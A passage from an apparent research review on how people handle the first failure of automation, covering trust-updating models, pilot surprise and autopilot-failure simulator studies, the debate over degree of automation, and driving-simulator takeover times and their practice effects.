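expected chance of failure on the next trip = 0.0059 × 5% ≈ 0.03%

Then the system fails. This rules out the possibility that it never fails, so the user is now certain that it fails on 5% of trips. The expected chance of failure rises about 170-fold, from 0.03% to 5%. The size of this increase depends heavily on how many good trips came before the failure.

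| Good trips before the failure | Expected chance just before | Expected chance just after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 5% | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 1.3% | 5% | 3.8 times |
| 100 | 0.03% | 5% | 170 times |

The first two rows match the numbers of correct diagnoses before the final failure in the Berlin experiment. If people reasoned like this, the first failure would be only slightly more surprising after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. That would help explain why Manzey and colleagues found no increase in errors, and we could infer little from their result about what happens after 100 or 1,000 good trips.

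The 170 depends on the user taking "never fails" seriously. If the user instead starts out considering every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the expected chance of failure after 100 good trips is 1 in 102, or about 1%. One failure then only doubles it, to 2 in 103, or about 2%. So the calculation gives some support to the idea that a first failure differs in kind, but only for people who had more or less ruled failure out.

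The model also leaves out several things. The user never forgets, so in the two-hypothesis version the 5% never comes down again, however many good trips follow. The user also treats all trips alike, although 100 trips in sunshine are little evidence of how the system copes with fog. The model gives how likely the user thinks a failure is, not how often the user would miss one. Someone who thinks a failure is 170 times more likely will not be 170 times better at noticing it, and may still not know how to respond. Finally, the user has to know that a failure occurred. A driver who doesn't notice a silent failure learns nothing from it and will be just as surprised by the next one.

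Unlike this calculation, people don't weigh all their experience equally. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students identified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each of 120 to 160 decisions, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning during most of the experiments.

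Strickland and colleagues fitted seven models of learning, and a baseline with no learning, to each student's estimates. A Bayesian model with a single fixed reliability fitted poorly, because the most recent outcome affected people much more than earlier ones. The best overall was a version of the delta rule, in which people move their estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

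The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. In the best-fitting version, a person keeps two such estimates, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow one but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

In one group, the average slow learning rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. Suppose someone with these values has come to believe that an aid is 100% reliable, and it makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 97% and the fast one to 65%. The gap is just over the threshold, so the person now thinks the aid is 65% reliable. After one more correct answer, the fast estimate rises to 77%, the gap falls below the threshold, and the person returns to the slow estimate of 97%. On this account, a failure causes alarm that a single success can largely remove, and also a small loss of confidence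 that takes about 23 successes to halve.

This average may not describe any real person, though. One model clearly fitted best for 83% of the students, but the best model differed between students. Some hardly updated their estimates. Others kept the same estimate until they had good evidence that it was wrong, and then changed it sharply. Strickland and colleagues suspect that experienced operators may become more like this second group, which would make a first failure after years of use more of a shock than the delta rule implies.

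The experiments also provide more evidence about later failures than first ones. Even in its most reliable phase, the aid made an error in about one in 20 decisions, so no student saw it perform perfectly for long. The students had only one task, and they always found out when the aid was wrong. They reported a belief, which may not match how closely they would have watched the aid.

### How long the caution lasts

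*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured both what drivers believed about the automation and how much they watched the driving. In a simulator, 40 drivers used Level 3 automation on a motorway while watching YouTube videos on a tablet. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes. On the third, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Eye-tracking glasses recorded the share of time each driver spent looking at the driving task rather than the tablet.

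Drivers in the early-failure group watched the road more after the first swerve, then went back to their videos. By the end of the drive, only about 11 minutes after the second swerve, their monitoring did not differ significantly from its level at the start. Their trust also fell immediately but recovered more gradually. Ebinger and colleagues suggest that drivers have to fit the failure into their understanding of the system before they can trust it again, although the study did not measure that understanding.

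Trust fell by 35% on average after a late first swerve and by 31% after an early one, a difference well within chance. The late group had driven only about 17 km further before its first swerve, a very short additional exposure.

These results are tentative. The analysis covered only 19 drivers, so it could have missed a modest lasting increase in monitoring. The swerves were also not entirely new to the drivers, because the car had drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times on the previous drive. Ebinger and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling drivers that each drive used a different version of the system. They did not report whether drivers handled the second swerve better than the first, so the study shows that caution faded but not how this affects takeovers.

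The Berlin students, by contrast, kept up their extra checking, even though Reichenbach and colleagues report that the students' trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. One likely reason is that an alarm prompted each check, which took only a few clicks. A driver watching a video has to decide every few seconds whether to look up, and each uneventful glance makes the next seem less worthwhile. Caution may therefore last longer when it is part of a procedure than when it depends on continuous watching.

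*Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of how the brain responds to errors by automated agents, uses "first failure effect" to mean that the first failure has a strong, lasting influence on how a person deals with the system afterwards. This can be true whether or not people handled the first failure badly.

A long enough period without failures might return people to where they were before their first failure. The driving study suggests that attention could return within minutes. Belief may take longer, and people may never completely forget what the failure looks like. The Berlin comparison of second failures after five and after 20 correct diagnoses comes closest to testing this directly, but it involved too few errors to show whether caution had faded.

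None of these experiments left more than about two hours between failures, so none measured takeovers by drivers whose last failure was a year ago. Such a driver may remember the chime but still be absorbed in a video when it sounds. Until someone tests people after gaps of that length, the cautious choice for a safety case is to use the figure for first failures.

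## Flight simulators and the question of expertise

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who had learned their task a few hours or days earlier. Professional pilots have years of practice and regularly rehearse emergencies, so they might handle a first failure as well as any later one. Simulator studies suggest that training doesn't protect them from surprise, but few of these studies compare a pilot's first automation failure with later ones.

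### What pilots fail to notice

The largest collection of figures comes from Wickens and colleagues, who used it in 2009 to test N-SEEV, their model of attention. They pooled miss rates from 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened during a flight. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed almost the same data, including only cases where the pilots had no training for the event and no hint that it might occur. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall, although all were clearly visible.

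| Where the event appeared | Miss rate, first event | Miss rate, later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots missed first events outside the window more than twice as often as later ones. Part of that difference comes from the highway-in-the-sky display, which was more common in the studies of first events. Pilots missed 55% of these first events with the display and 33% without it.

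The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. They imply that the display was on for about three-quarters of the first outside events, but only about a sixth of the later ones. If it had been on for about a sixth of the first events too, pilots would have missed about 37% of them instead of 50%. That is still well above 23%, so the display probably accounts for about half of the difference. The estimate assumes that all the averages describe the same set of events, which is only approximately true because not every study contributed to every average.

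Most of these events also involved no automation failure. They included an aircraft or radio tower in the flight path, another aircraft on the runway, a warning light and a severe weather alert. The 50% is therefore a miss rate for first surprises of many kinds, and a safety case should not present it as a miss rate for first automation failures.

The order of events made no difference when they appeared on the instruments, where signs of an autopilot fault often show up. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots brought expectations from real flying, where cockpit events are more common than hazards outside, so the first one in an experiment surprised them less. Wickens and colleagues had not expected this result and suspected that other differences between the two sets of studies had hidden an effect. If Hooey and colleagues are right, how much a first failure surprises someone depends on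 their whole career and not just on the hour in the simulator. Either way, pilots missed about two in five cockpit events, including later ones.

The collection is also weaker evidence about airline crews than its size suggests. Many of the participants were general aviation pilots flying alone, and Hooey and colleagues expect that two pilots would miss fewer events. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include accident reports as well. But in nearly all the relevant reports, the pilots had eventually noticed the event, and very quickly if it affected how the aircraft handled. The researchers could seldom tell from the reports how long noticing had taken.

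### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

A more direct way to study surprise is to give the same pilots the same emergency with and without warning. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, did something close to this in a study published in 2013, which tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched those they had practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

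This limits how much we can expect from Wickens's suggestion that people should experience a failure during training. The 747 pilots had practised these emergencies, and the practice worked perfectly for the versions they knew. A driver who has rehearsed one takeover at the dealer's may likewise be ready for little beyond that takeover. However, the unfamiliar versions differed from the practised ones in both timing and appearance, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from surprise alone.

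In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested 20 airline pilots who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. Each pilot faced the same aerodynamic stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The pilots first practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls, and repeated the last one until it went well. For the expected stall, the experimenters told the pilot it would happen as the aircraft crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they pretended that the session had moved on to a study of spatial illusions. About five seconds before the landmark, they asked the pilot to look down and rate any motion sickness, then stalled the aircraft with a sudden tailwind and a hidden change to the pitch trim.

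| Step in the recovery procedure | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before correcting the roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep it down enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots carried out fewer of these steps when surprised, and none carried out more. Their first control input came after an average of 4.1 seconds, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall. They probably spent some of the extra time looking up from the sickness scale, so Landman and colleagues caution against attributing all of it to surprise.

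Landman and colleagues varied the order of the two stalls between pilots and found no significant difference between the two orders. Some pilots had therefore recovered from an identical stall only minutes before the surprise one, with no detectable benefit. With only 20 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, it suggests that experiencing a failure helps mainly by making people expect another, and helps much less once they have stopped expecting one. This supports using first-failure figures for drivers whose last failure was years ago.

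The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. Ten fewer pilots out of 20 began by pushing the nose down, yet every pilot recovered without approaching the aircraft's safety limits. The average loss of altitude rose only from about 1,510 to 1,690 feet. That difference hardly matters at 20,000 feet, but it could be decisive just after take-off. A safety case therefore needs to state whether its figure measures how well pilots follow the procedure or how well they avoid a crash.

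### When the autopilot itself fails

Wind caused the stalls in Landman's study, so the results show how pilots respond to surprise but not how they take over from failed automation. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, studied autopilot failures for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Twenty-nine instrument-rated pilots in the first experiment and 24 in the second flew a simulated Piper Malibu, a light aircraft. Half of the second group held airline transport licences. The experimenters told the pilots that they were studying routine autopilot use. During a flight of just over an hour, the autopilot or a system it relied on failed in four different ways, about 15 minutes apart.

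| Malfunction | What the experimenters timed | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast roll (12–15° per second) | First response | 3.1 s | 1.1–4.9 s |
| Moderate roll (6° per second) | Switching off the autopilot | 8.5 s | 1.8–107.1 s |
| Slow nose-down drift (0.2° per second) | First response | 12.5 s | 0.3–73.7 s |
| False attitude indicator, which the autopilot follows | First diagnosis | 34.8 s | 12.7–263 s |

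These figures mix first and later failures. Each pilot experienced four malfunctions, so about three-quarters of the responses were to later autopilot failures, and Beringer and Harris did not compare responses by order of failure. The times also measure different actions. A pilot could hold the controls against the autopilot before switching it off, so the time to switch it off can be much longer than the takeover time. The shortest response to the slow drift, 0.3 seconds, was probably a coincidence, since the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree by then.

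Response times for the conspicuous failure fell in a narrow range, but those for the subtle ones had long tails, with some pilots taking more than a minute. At the time, the FAA certified autopilots on the assumption that a pilot would notice an obvious malfunction within a second and start to recover three seconds later. The median pilot met that four-second limit for the fast roll but not for the moderate one.

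The most dangerous malfunction was a runaway of the pitch trim, the mechanism that holds the nose at a steady angle without constant pressure on the controls. The trim motor kept pushing the nose down while the autopilot pulled against it, which hid the problem at first. Switching off the autopilot did not stop the motor. The pilot had to pull a circuit breaker, or hold down a switch until they could. The median pilot took some action after 6.1 seconds, but 13 of the 24 flights ended with the aircraft about to hit the ground or exceeding its speed limit. Seven of those 13 pilots had an audible warning.

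A quick takeover is therefore not necessarily a safe one. The simple product of request rate, late takeovers and crash risk leaves out cases where a pilot acts promptly but does the wrong thing, or only part of what the failure requires. For failures that need an unusual response, a safety case would need a separate term for prompt but unsuccessful takeovers, and that term could be the largest.

Beringer and Harris also provide rare evidence about the effect of a long gap between failures. Some pilots in their second experiment had experienced four autopilot failures in the same simulator during the first experiment, nine months earlier. Beringer and Harris found no systematic difference between these pilots and the newcomers. This fits the idea that the benefit of an earlier failure fades, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small. Most of the malfunctions were also new to the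 returning pilots, so the earlier practice might not have helped even if they had remembered it perfectly.

In the first experiment, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster to three of the four malfunctions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. Pilots' experience was not significantly related to their performance in the second experiment.

After a slow roll in the first experiment, pilots with more recent instrument practice and instruction took longer to switch off the autopilot. Many of them chose to fly against it while working out what was wrong, and some organisations prefer their pilots to handle mild malfunctions this way. Someone who looked only at the time to switch off could mistake this deliberate choice for inattention. The delay did no harm there, but it is riskier when a failure worsens out of sight, as a trim runaway does.

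How a failure shows itself may matter more than the pilot's training. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, describes a 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues with autopilot failures during simulated final approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures (18%) in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 (2%) in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. With so many failures, most were presumably not the pilot's first. A car that stops steering on a straight motorway presents a similar problem, because nothing looks wrong until the road bends.

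### Does more automation cost experts anything?

Wickens's prediction that failures are harder to handle at a higher degree of automation is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Its main support is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which he published with Linda Onnasch and two others. Those experiments included few real operators doing complex work, so researchers have long argued about whether the prediction holds for experts.

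The leading sceptics are Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, list simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. In another paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question why design guidance relies on models that may not predict how people perform in complex work.

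In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. Eight crews of three ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three versions of a computerised aid that automated progressively more of the work. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and they scored better on a questionnaire meant to measure situation awareness.

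The strongest argument on this side is that the study tested the kind of people and work that a safety case covers. Operators have procedures, teammates and years of training that a student alone at a screen lacks. If that support offsets the drawbacks of automation found in the laboratory, a designer who avoids automation because of the laboratory results may give up its benefits needlessly. Some older evidence also favours the sceptics. Gawron reports that in a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry, 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft missed failures on the axis they were controlling by hand but none on an axis the automation was controlling.

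Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test, because the valve stuck but the aid kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults, and does not fail itself, might well help more when it does more of the task. A proper test would have the aid suggest a wrong step or stop working in the middle of a procedure.

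Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measurements. The questionnaire asked which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation improved normal work but made failures harder to handle. They think the operators' reports of feeling more out of the loop with more automation deserved more weight.

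The small sample is another weakness. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A much smaller drop in performance could go unnoticed and still matter a great deal for safety. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the burden of proof lies with those who predict the drop, and they suspect that any such drop outside the laboratory is trivially small. That is reasonable in a scientific argument, but a safety case can't rely on it, because there the burden is on whoever says the system is safe.

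Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used measure of situation awareness, later accepted most of these objections but considered the stuck valve a fair test. Many accidents begin with a fault elsewhere that automation then has to handle, such as the faulty sensor data that the automation on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on. Her strongest argument for the lumberjack effect is that experts do have the kind of accidents it predicts. She reviewed 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents and classified 58% as involving people who were out of the loop. This shows that expertise doesn't fully protect against such accidents, but not how often experts fail, because the list leaves out flights on which a crew caught the problem.

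Endsley also pointed out that every scenario in the nuclear study involved a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one. This is the objection that matters most for first failures. Eight crews met four faults each, so only eight of the 32 faults were a crew's first. Even with a balanced order, only two crews would have met their first fault at each degree of automation. The aid never failed, so the study contains no first failures of the automation under test.

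Experts could show the lumberjack effect without the first-failure effect, or the reverse. Crews might cope equally well at every degree of automation and still do worse the first time an aid gives them wrong advice. The Berlin design could settle whether they do if licensed crews used an aid that was sometimes wrong. At the Berlin students' error rates, the experiment would need about 75 crews in each of two groups. With three operators per crew, that is about 450 operators, compared with 24 in the nuclear study.

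## Repeated takeovers in driving simulators

Researchers have studied takeovers far more often with drivers than with pilots or control-room crews, and nearly always in simulators. Each volunteer usually takes over several times, so these experiments are good for measuring how people improve with practice, but their averages mostly reflect takeovers by people who have already done it before.

### Nine takeovers in one visit

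Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, followed a common procedure with 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each volunteer first heard what the automation could and couldn't do, then took a ten-minute practice drive to get used to the simulator and to taking over.

In the first measured drive, the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the volunteer did a memory task. The volunteer watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A collision blocked the lane seven seconds ahead, or about 194 metres away. The volunteer stopped the task, took control, passed the collision on the left, moved back to the right and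 handed control back to the car. After a break to rate how risky and how rushed the takeover had felt, the volunteer repeated the sequence eight more times, with different amounts of traffic and harder or easier versions of the memory task.

By the last drive, the volunteer had already avoided eight very similar collisions. Takeover requests came after every 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, at least 6,000 times as often as the one per 100 hours assumed in the motorway example. The practice drive probably also included at least one takeover, since it was meant to familiarise people with the process. If so, none of the 513 measured takeovers was a first failure.

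Liang and colleagues arranged the nine scenarios in a Latin square, so that each scenario came up about equally often in each position, but the average takeover time still includes the benefit of practice. Suppose drivers take 3.7 seconds at their first takeover and 2.7 seconds at each of the other eight. Their average is 2.8 seconds, which is 0.9 seconds faster than their first takeover and only 0.1 seconds slower than the later ones.

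### How much faster the second takeover is

The best estimate of the benefit of practice comes from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. It covers 129 studies and 520 mean takeover times from 4,556 participants, and the overall mean is 2.72 seconds. That mean includes both first and later takeovers. Later ones probably make up most of the data, because in 92 of the studies each person drove under several conditions and so usually took over more than once.

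Zhang and colleagues measured what affects takeover time by pairing conditions from the same experiment, subtracting one mean takeover time from the other, and averaging the differences across experiments.

| Comparison | Average difference in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget against short | 1.35 s slower | 6 to 17 |
| Handheld device against none | 1.33 s slower | 6 to 17 |
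| Second takeover against first | 1.00 s faster | 6 to 17 |
| Takeover request against none | 0.58 s faster | 6 to 17 |
| Predictable request against unpredictable | 0.54 s faster | 4 or 5 |

The ranges in the last column follow from how Zhang and colleagues did their analysis. They analysed a comparison only if at least four studies had made it, and no comparison had more than 17. Their significance test needed at least six studies to give a positive result, so each significant difference in the table is based on 6 to 17 studies. Only the difference for predictable requests is not significant. They list it among findings from five or fewer studies, so it is based on four or five.

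A previous takeover therefore made about three-quarters as much difference as not holding a device. The true benefit could be larger than one second, because some drivers had already practised before their first measured takeover and the means leave out anyone who never responded. It could also be smaller, because researchers may have been more likely to report a comparison of first and second takeovers when they noticed a difference. Although 92 studies tested people under several conditions, at most 17 supplied this comparison.

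According to the paper's abstract, all three of its methods showed this effect, but only the comparisons within experiments did. The other two methods related takeover time to 18 features of each study, which did not include the number of earlier takeovers. Zhang and colleagues also left out how long the car had driven itself before the request, because papers often did not report it. Their results therefore give no evidence about the effect of long exposure.

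In the "predictable" studies, requests came at regular intervals, or drivers could see from the traffic or weather that one was coming. The 0.54 seconds therefore measures the benefit of knowing when a request will come, whereas a driver at a second takeover mainly knows that requests happen and what they are like. Because of this difference, and because the figure comes from other comparisons, it doesn't show that expectation accounts for about half of the improvement at a second takeover.

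Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, used data from six simulator experiments to build equations that predict how a takeover goes. Of the seven variables they tested, the time budget, the traffic density and the number of earlier takeovers had strong effects. The side task, the driver's age and the lane mattered much less. The equations accurately predicted takeover times and crash probabilities in 729 takeovers from five other experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that in all six original experiments, two crashed vehicles blocked the driver's lane. The first and later events are therefore comparable, but the experiments don't show whether practice with one emergency helps with a different one.

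A 2019 review by McDonald and colleagues, one of the six earlier reviews that Liang and colleagues drew on for their own, covered 83 articles on takeovers and found effects of repetition in nearly every study. Repetition had the strongest effect of the driver-related factors it considered, which included age, trust, fatigue and alcohol. The review describes the effect in the equations of Gold and colleagues as logarithmic, so each further takeover helps less than the one before. On a logarithmic curve, the improvement from the first takeover to the second is as large as that from the second to the fourth, or from the fourth to the eighth. Discarding the first takeover as practice would therefore still leave responses from drivers with different amounts of practice.

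### What preparation changes

A 2017 simulator study tested how prior familiarisation with takeover requests affects a driver's first takeover. One group received no preparation, another read a description of takeover requests, a third experienced a request beforehand, and a fourth had both. All four groups then faced two takeover situations, and familiarisation improved performance more in the first than in the second.

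We would expect this if a single takeover teaches people much of what preparation does. By the second situation, even the unprepared drivers had some experience. A practice takeover therefore moves the first failure into the practice drive, which researchers usually don't analyse. The measured takeovers may then show little effect of order, even if the drivers handled the practice takeover badly.

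Preparation seems to affect how quickly drivers take over more clearly than how well they do it. McDonald and colleagues concluded that a description can shorten the first takeover, and that a request can also do so if it explains the situation or tells the driver what to do. They found no clear overall effect of training on how well people controlled the car afterwards, although its benefit could depend on whether it was the driver's first takeover. The type of practice may matter too. Payre and colleagues (2016) gave some drivers only basic practice and others a session in which the automation also overtook several times. Takeover times were longer among drivers who had only the basic practice and reported high trust.

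In the familiarisation study, all four groups trusted the automation more after using it than before, despite the two takeovers. But the drivers studied by Ebinger and colleagues lost trust when their car swerved without warning. Drivers may see a timely request as a sign that the system is working properly. If so, disbelief is unlikely to explain why first takeovers are slow after a request. Where the driver was looking should also matter less when the request comes with a loud sound. Poor understanding and lack of practice are more plausible explanations. The unprepared group reported the highest trust both before and after the drive, so new owners who skip the manual may be the most trusting and also the least ready to take over.

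### From the mean to the slow tail

Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where drivers were slower on average. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82 across 397 conditions. A factor that adds a second to the mean is therefore likely to delay the slowest drivers by more than a second.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose practised drivers average 2.7 seconds and first-time drivers 3.7 seconds, with a time budget of seven seconds. The last column assumes that times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed curve.

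| Drivers | Mean | Standard deviation | Share later than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 2.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.4% |
| First-time, with the same spread | 3.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.9% |
| First-time, with a spread that grows with the mean | 3.7 s | 1.5 s | 3.2% |

Late takeovers are about eight times as common among first-time drivers as among practised ones, but would be only about twice as common if both groups' takeover times had the same spread.

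The correlation makes a mean more informative, but it can't show how often the slowest responses occur, because it relates averages and spreads across conditions and doesn't describe the shape of the distribution within each one. A driver who has fallen asleep may not fit the curve at all. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, the slowest one in 100,000. They conclude that their analysis is unsuitable for estimating the likelihood of a crash or recommending a safe time budget.

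Some later work makes the meta-analysis look more informative about individuals than it is. Liang and colleagues, in both their experiment and their review, describe the 520 mean times as 520 takeovers, so the range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds appears to cover individual responses rather than group averages. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, so some of its members probably took about half a minute. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) repeats a complaint from the review by McDonald and colleagues that most researchers still report mainly means.

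### When a faster takeover is worse

Drivers often take over quickly because they have little time. Liang and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment led by Christian Gold in which drivers given five seconds' warning of an obstacle took over after an average of 2.10 seconds, and drivers given seven seconds' warning after 2.89 seconds. This left them an average of 2.9 and 4.1 seconds, respectively, to avoid the obstacle.

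The takeover buffer is the time left after the driver takes control. In the Delft experiment, buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best results for safety and comfort. Adding a buffer of that length to the predicted takeover time, as Liang and colleagues propose, could work well for practised drivers. But if the prediction comes from people who had already taken over several times, someone taking over for the first time might get a buffer about a second shorter than intended.

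A slower response can also be a sensible choice. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how quickly drivers can take over and how quickly they want to. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Some studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with a short time budget or a high mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering.

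The same distinction makes the one-second improvement at the second takeover harder to interpret. Drivers may have become more capable, or they may have realised that the experimenter was timing them. Measures of takeover quality help separate these explanations. McDonald and colleagues report that with repetition, drivers crashed less often, kept more time between themselves and a collision, and accelerated less sharply in any direction. This suggests they got better at taking over.

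Drivers learn some takeover skills more slowly than others. Russell and colleagues (2016) found that drivers made more corrective steering movements after a takeover than in ordinary manual driving, and that this difference disappeared only after ten repetitions. A driver's second takeover could therefore be much faster than the first but still involve extra steering corrections.

### Silent failures, 192 times each

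Only 34 of the 520 means in the meta-analysis come from conditions without a takeover request. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, by the psychologist Callum Mole and colleagues (2020), describes one of the most detailed experiments on silent failures. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds watched a simulated car drive itself around bends at about 18 mph. In each 15-second trial, the steering developed an error after five to nine seconds, and the car began to drift. The most severe error would have taken it off the road in 2.2 seconds and the mildest in almost 20.

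The drivers' only instruction was to keep the car within the road edges. They kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it. Each driver did 192 trials, and the steering failed in every one. In half the trials, they also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

For each extra second before the car would have left the road, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and had about 0.36 seconds more remaining when they did. They left the road in nine trials, or 0.25%. This rate almost entirely reflects later failures, since at most 20 of the 3,840 trials could contain a driver's first encounter with a failure. The drivers also knew that the car was likely to drift within seconds, so the rate doesn't measure how often an unsuspecting driver would fail to notice.

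Repeated takeovers can be used to estimate how much an alert, practised driver's responses vary. A single failure per person can't show whether a slow response came from a slow driver or from a normally quick driver on a bad attempt. Mole and colleagues gave each driver 192 trials, so they could separate the two. About 61% of the variation in the time drivers had left came from differences among each person's own responses, and about 35% from differences between people. Excluding slow drivers would therefore remove only part of the risk. With this many trials, the researchers could also detect small effects of the listening task, which left drivers with about 0.1 seconds less and made their first steering correction about 12% smaller in equally urgent situations.

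Mole and colleagues then used these results to simulate drivers they had not tested. When a failure would take the car off the road in two seconds, the simulated drivers took over too late in 1.3% of cases without the listening task and 4.4% with it. They call their predictions a lower bound on the real risk, partly because the participants had experienced so many failures, faced no traffic and had few visual distractions.

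To illustrate what surprise might do, they added the one-second difference from the meta-analysis to every response time. In two examples, a car goes straight on at a bend and reaches the edge of its lane in 1.6 seconds on a rural road or 2.7 seconds on a motorway. With the extra second, more than 75% of these failures ended with the car leaving its lane. The increase is steep because the average driver in their model takes over with about 0.9 seconds left on the rural road and 1.3 on the motorway.

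The 75% shows how sensitive the outcome is to a small delay, but nobody has measured that rate in first failures. The extra second comes mostly from announced takeovers, often with several seconds to spare, and drivers might respond more urgently to a car that is about to leave the road. Mole and colleagues also use the extra second to represent the effect of unpredictability, although it is the difference between first and second takeovers. The meta-analysis gives 0.54 seconds for predictability. But a driver who is looking away could be delayed by much more than a second. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), the automation switched off after drivers had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. The drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it. McDonald and colleagues report these figures without separating first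 failures from later ones.

### Order in recent studies

Recent researchers know that practice affects takeovers, but they often try to balance out the effect rather than report it. None of the four stages of the Delft analysis compared takeovers by their order. The review by Liang and colleagues lists 28 example conditions by age, side task, urgency, traffic and type of request, but not by whether the takeover was the driver's first. It does describe a 2021 model that uses the number of earlier takeovers to help set the time budget, so the information is available to researchers.

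Experiments sometimes balance the order of hazards only partly. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), drivers responded faster and more steadily to a crash than to a less certain hazard. But the researchers had not fully randomised the order, and they acknowledge that encountering the uncertain hazard early may have made drivers more vigilant when the crash came.

Practice effects can also carry over into computer models of drivers. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a driver model based on the first seconds after 41 people aged 20 to 35 took over in a simulator. Unless such a model accounts for earlier takeovers, as the equations of Gold and colleagues do, its simulated driver will be as practised as the volunteers were on average.

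Researchers could often separate first takeovers from later ones without new experiments. Each of the 4,556 participants in the meta-analysis had a first takeover, even if it was in a practice drive. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish every takeover time as well as the mean and standard deviation. If researchers also published the order of the takeovers, including those from practice drives, safety analysts could estimate the slow tail for first takeovers directly.

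## What simulator experiments leave out

A volunteer in a driving simulator usually knows that a takeover is coming, has used the automation for less than an hour and is in no danger. Some differences from real driving probably make measured takeovers faster than they would be on the road, and others may make them slower. Anyone who uses the figures in a safety case has to judge each error separately, because there is little reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

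### A critique from inside the field

The sharpest criticism of takeover experiments comes from people who helped to build the field. Joost de Winter co-wrote the meta-analysis of 129 studies, and Neville Stanton co-wrote the earlier review of 25. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) estimate that researchers have published at least 200 experiments in which a driver gets a request to take over and has five to seven seconds to respond. They argue, from premises of varying strength, that this situation bears little resemblance to real automated driving and that older research could have supplied many of the results.

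Experiments nearly always include a takeover request, but real failures may come without one. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 cases in which automated test vehicles stopped driving themselves. The human initiated the change in three-quarters of them. Those people were trained safety drivers whose job was to step in if a situation might turn dangerous, so the figure doesn't show how often a Level 3 car sold to the public would fail without a takeover request. It does suggest that people often notice trouble before the car detects it, but a driver who is reading can't do this.

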